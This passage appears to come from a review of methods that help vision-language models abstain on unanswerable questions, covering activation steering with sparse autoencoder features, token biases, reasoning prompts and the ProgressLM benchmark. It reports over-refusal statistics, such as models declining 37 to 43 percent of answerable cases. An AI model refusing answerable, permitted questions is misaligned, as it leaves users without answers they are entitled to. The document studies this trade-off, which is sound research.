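In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) change a model's activations while it processes the prompt. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Using questions with an explicit "Unanswerable" option, they identified abstention features, which were more active when the model correctly declined to answer, and answering features, which were more active when it answered correctly. Their method strengthens three abstention features and suppresses three answering features. Both changes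 are stronger when the abstention features are already active, which limits the effect on ordinary questions.

They tested this on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B with UNK-VQA, a set of answerable questions and altered, unanswerable ones.

| Method | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Bias on the abstention option | 31.2% | 43.3% |
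| Rejecting low-probability answers | 31.1% | 44.8% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% |

The last three methods have almost the same accuracy on answerable questions, so comparing them on unanswerable ones is fair. Dr. No's recognition rate for unanswerable questions was 5 to 7 points higher than the other two methods'. All three still lost about six points of accuracy on answerable questions, and the steered model missed half of the unanswerable ones.

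On Miyai and colleagues' benchmark, Dr. No raised dual accuracy for mismatched images from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method tested. When the correct answer was absent from the choices, it reached only 30.2%, compared with 37.5% for the simple bias and 41.3% for rejecting low-probability answers. However, the rejection method lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.1% to 61.6%. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that Dr. No struggles with absent answers because the image and question still imply an answer, so the model has to detect that the list omits it.

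The token bias was less reliable on mismatched images, where correct abstention fell from 78.1% to 59.3%. A bias towards declining should not reduce abstention. Hasanov and colleagues chose the bias value on a different set of questions, and that value may have favoured answering. Developers who use a token bias should therefore tune it on questions like those the model will receive.

### Explicit reasoning

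Asking a model to reason before it answers could help it notice a mismatch, but can also make it refuse more often. In results that Vardi and colleagues compiled, asking LLaVA-NeXT-13B to think step by step raised correct abstention from 39.4% to 68.9%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 70.3% to 58.5%. An instruction on when to decline raised correct abstention about as much, to 69.5%, and lowered ordinary accuracy only to 66.6%.

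Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning on a different task in *ProgressLM*. A model receives a demonstration of a robot completing a job, as pictures or written steps, and one image from partway through. It must estimate how much of the job is done, or answer "N/A" if the image does not fit the demonstration. To make the unanswerable cases, they recoloured, replaced or removed an object in the image, or named a different object in the written steps. These mismatches are much subtler than a street scene in place of an X-ray.

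Most of the 14 models gave a progress estimate even when the image did not fit. InternVL3.5-38B recognised relatively many unanswerable cases, but it also refused 37% of answerable ones when the demonstrations were pictures and 43% when they were written.

With picture demonstrations, a prompt that asked for reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's false abstention rate from 28.3% to 52.2% but lowered InternVL3.5-38B's from 37.1% to 0.8%. GPT-5's rate stayed close to 1%.

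Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 45,000 examples, first on written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. It recognised unanswerable cases as well as or better than nearly all the other models. Its false abstention rate was 8.5% with picture demonstrations and 5.6% with written ones. With picture demonstrations, almost all the false abstentions occurred when the image was taken from a different camera angle than the demonstration. The model refused 11.7% of valid images when the angles differed and 0.1% when they matched. As in TIDE, false abstention was most common where a valid pair was hardest to recognise.

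The training examples included unanswerable cases, so the improvement may come from those cases rather than from the written reasoning. Training the same model on the same examples without the reasoning would separate the two effects.
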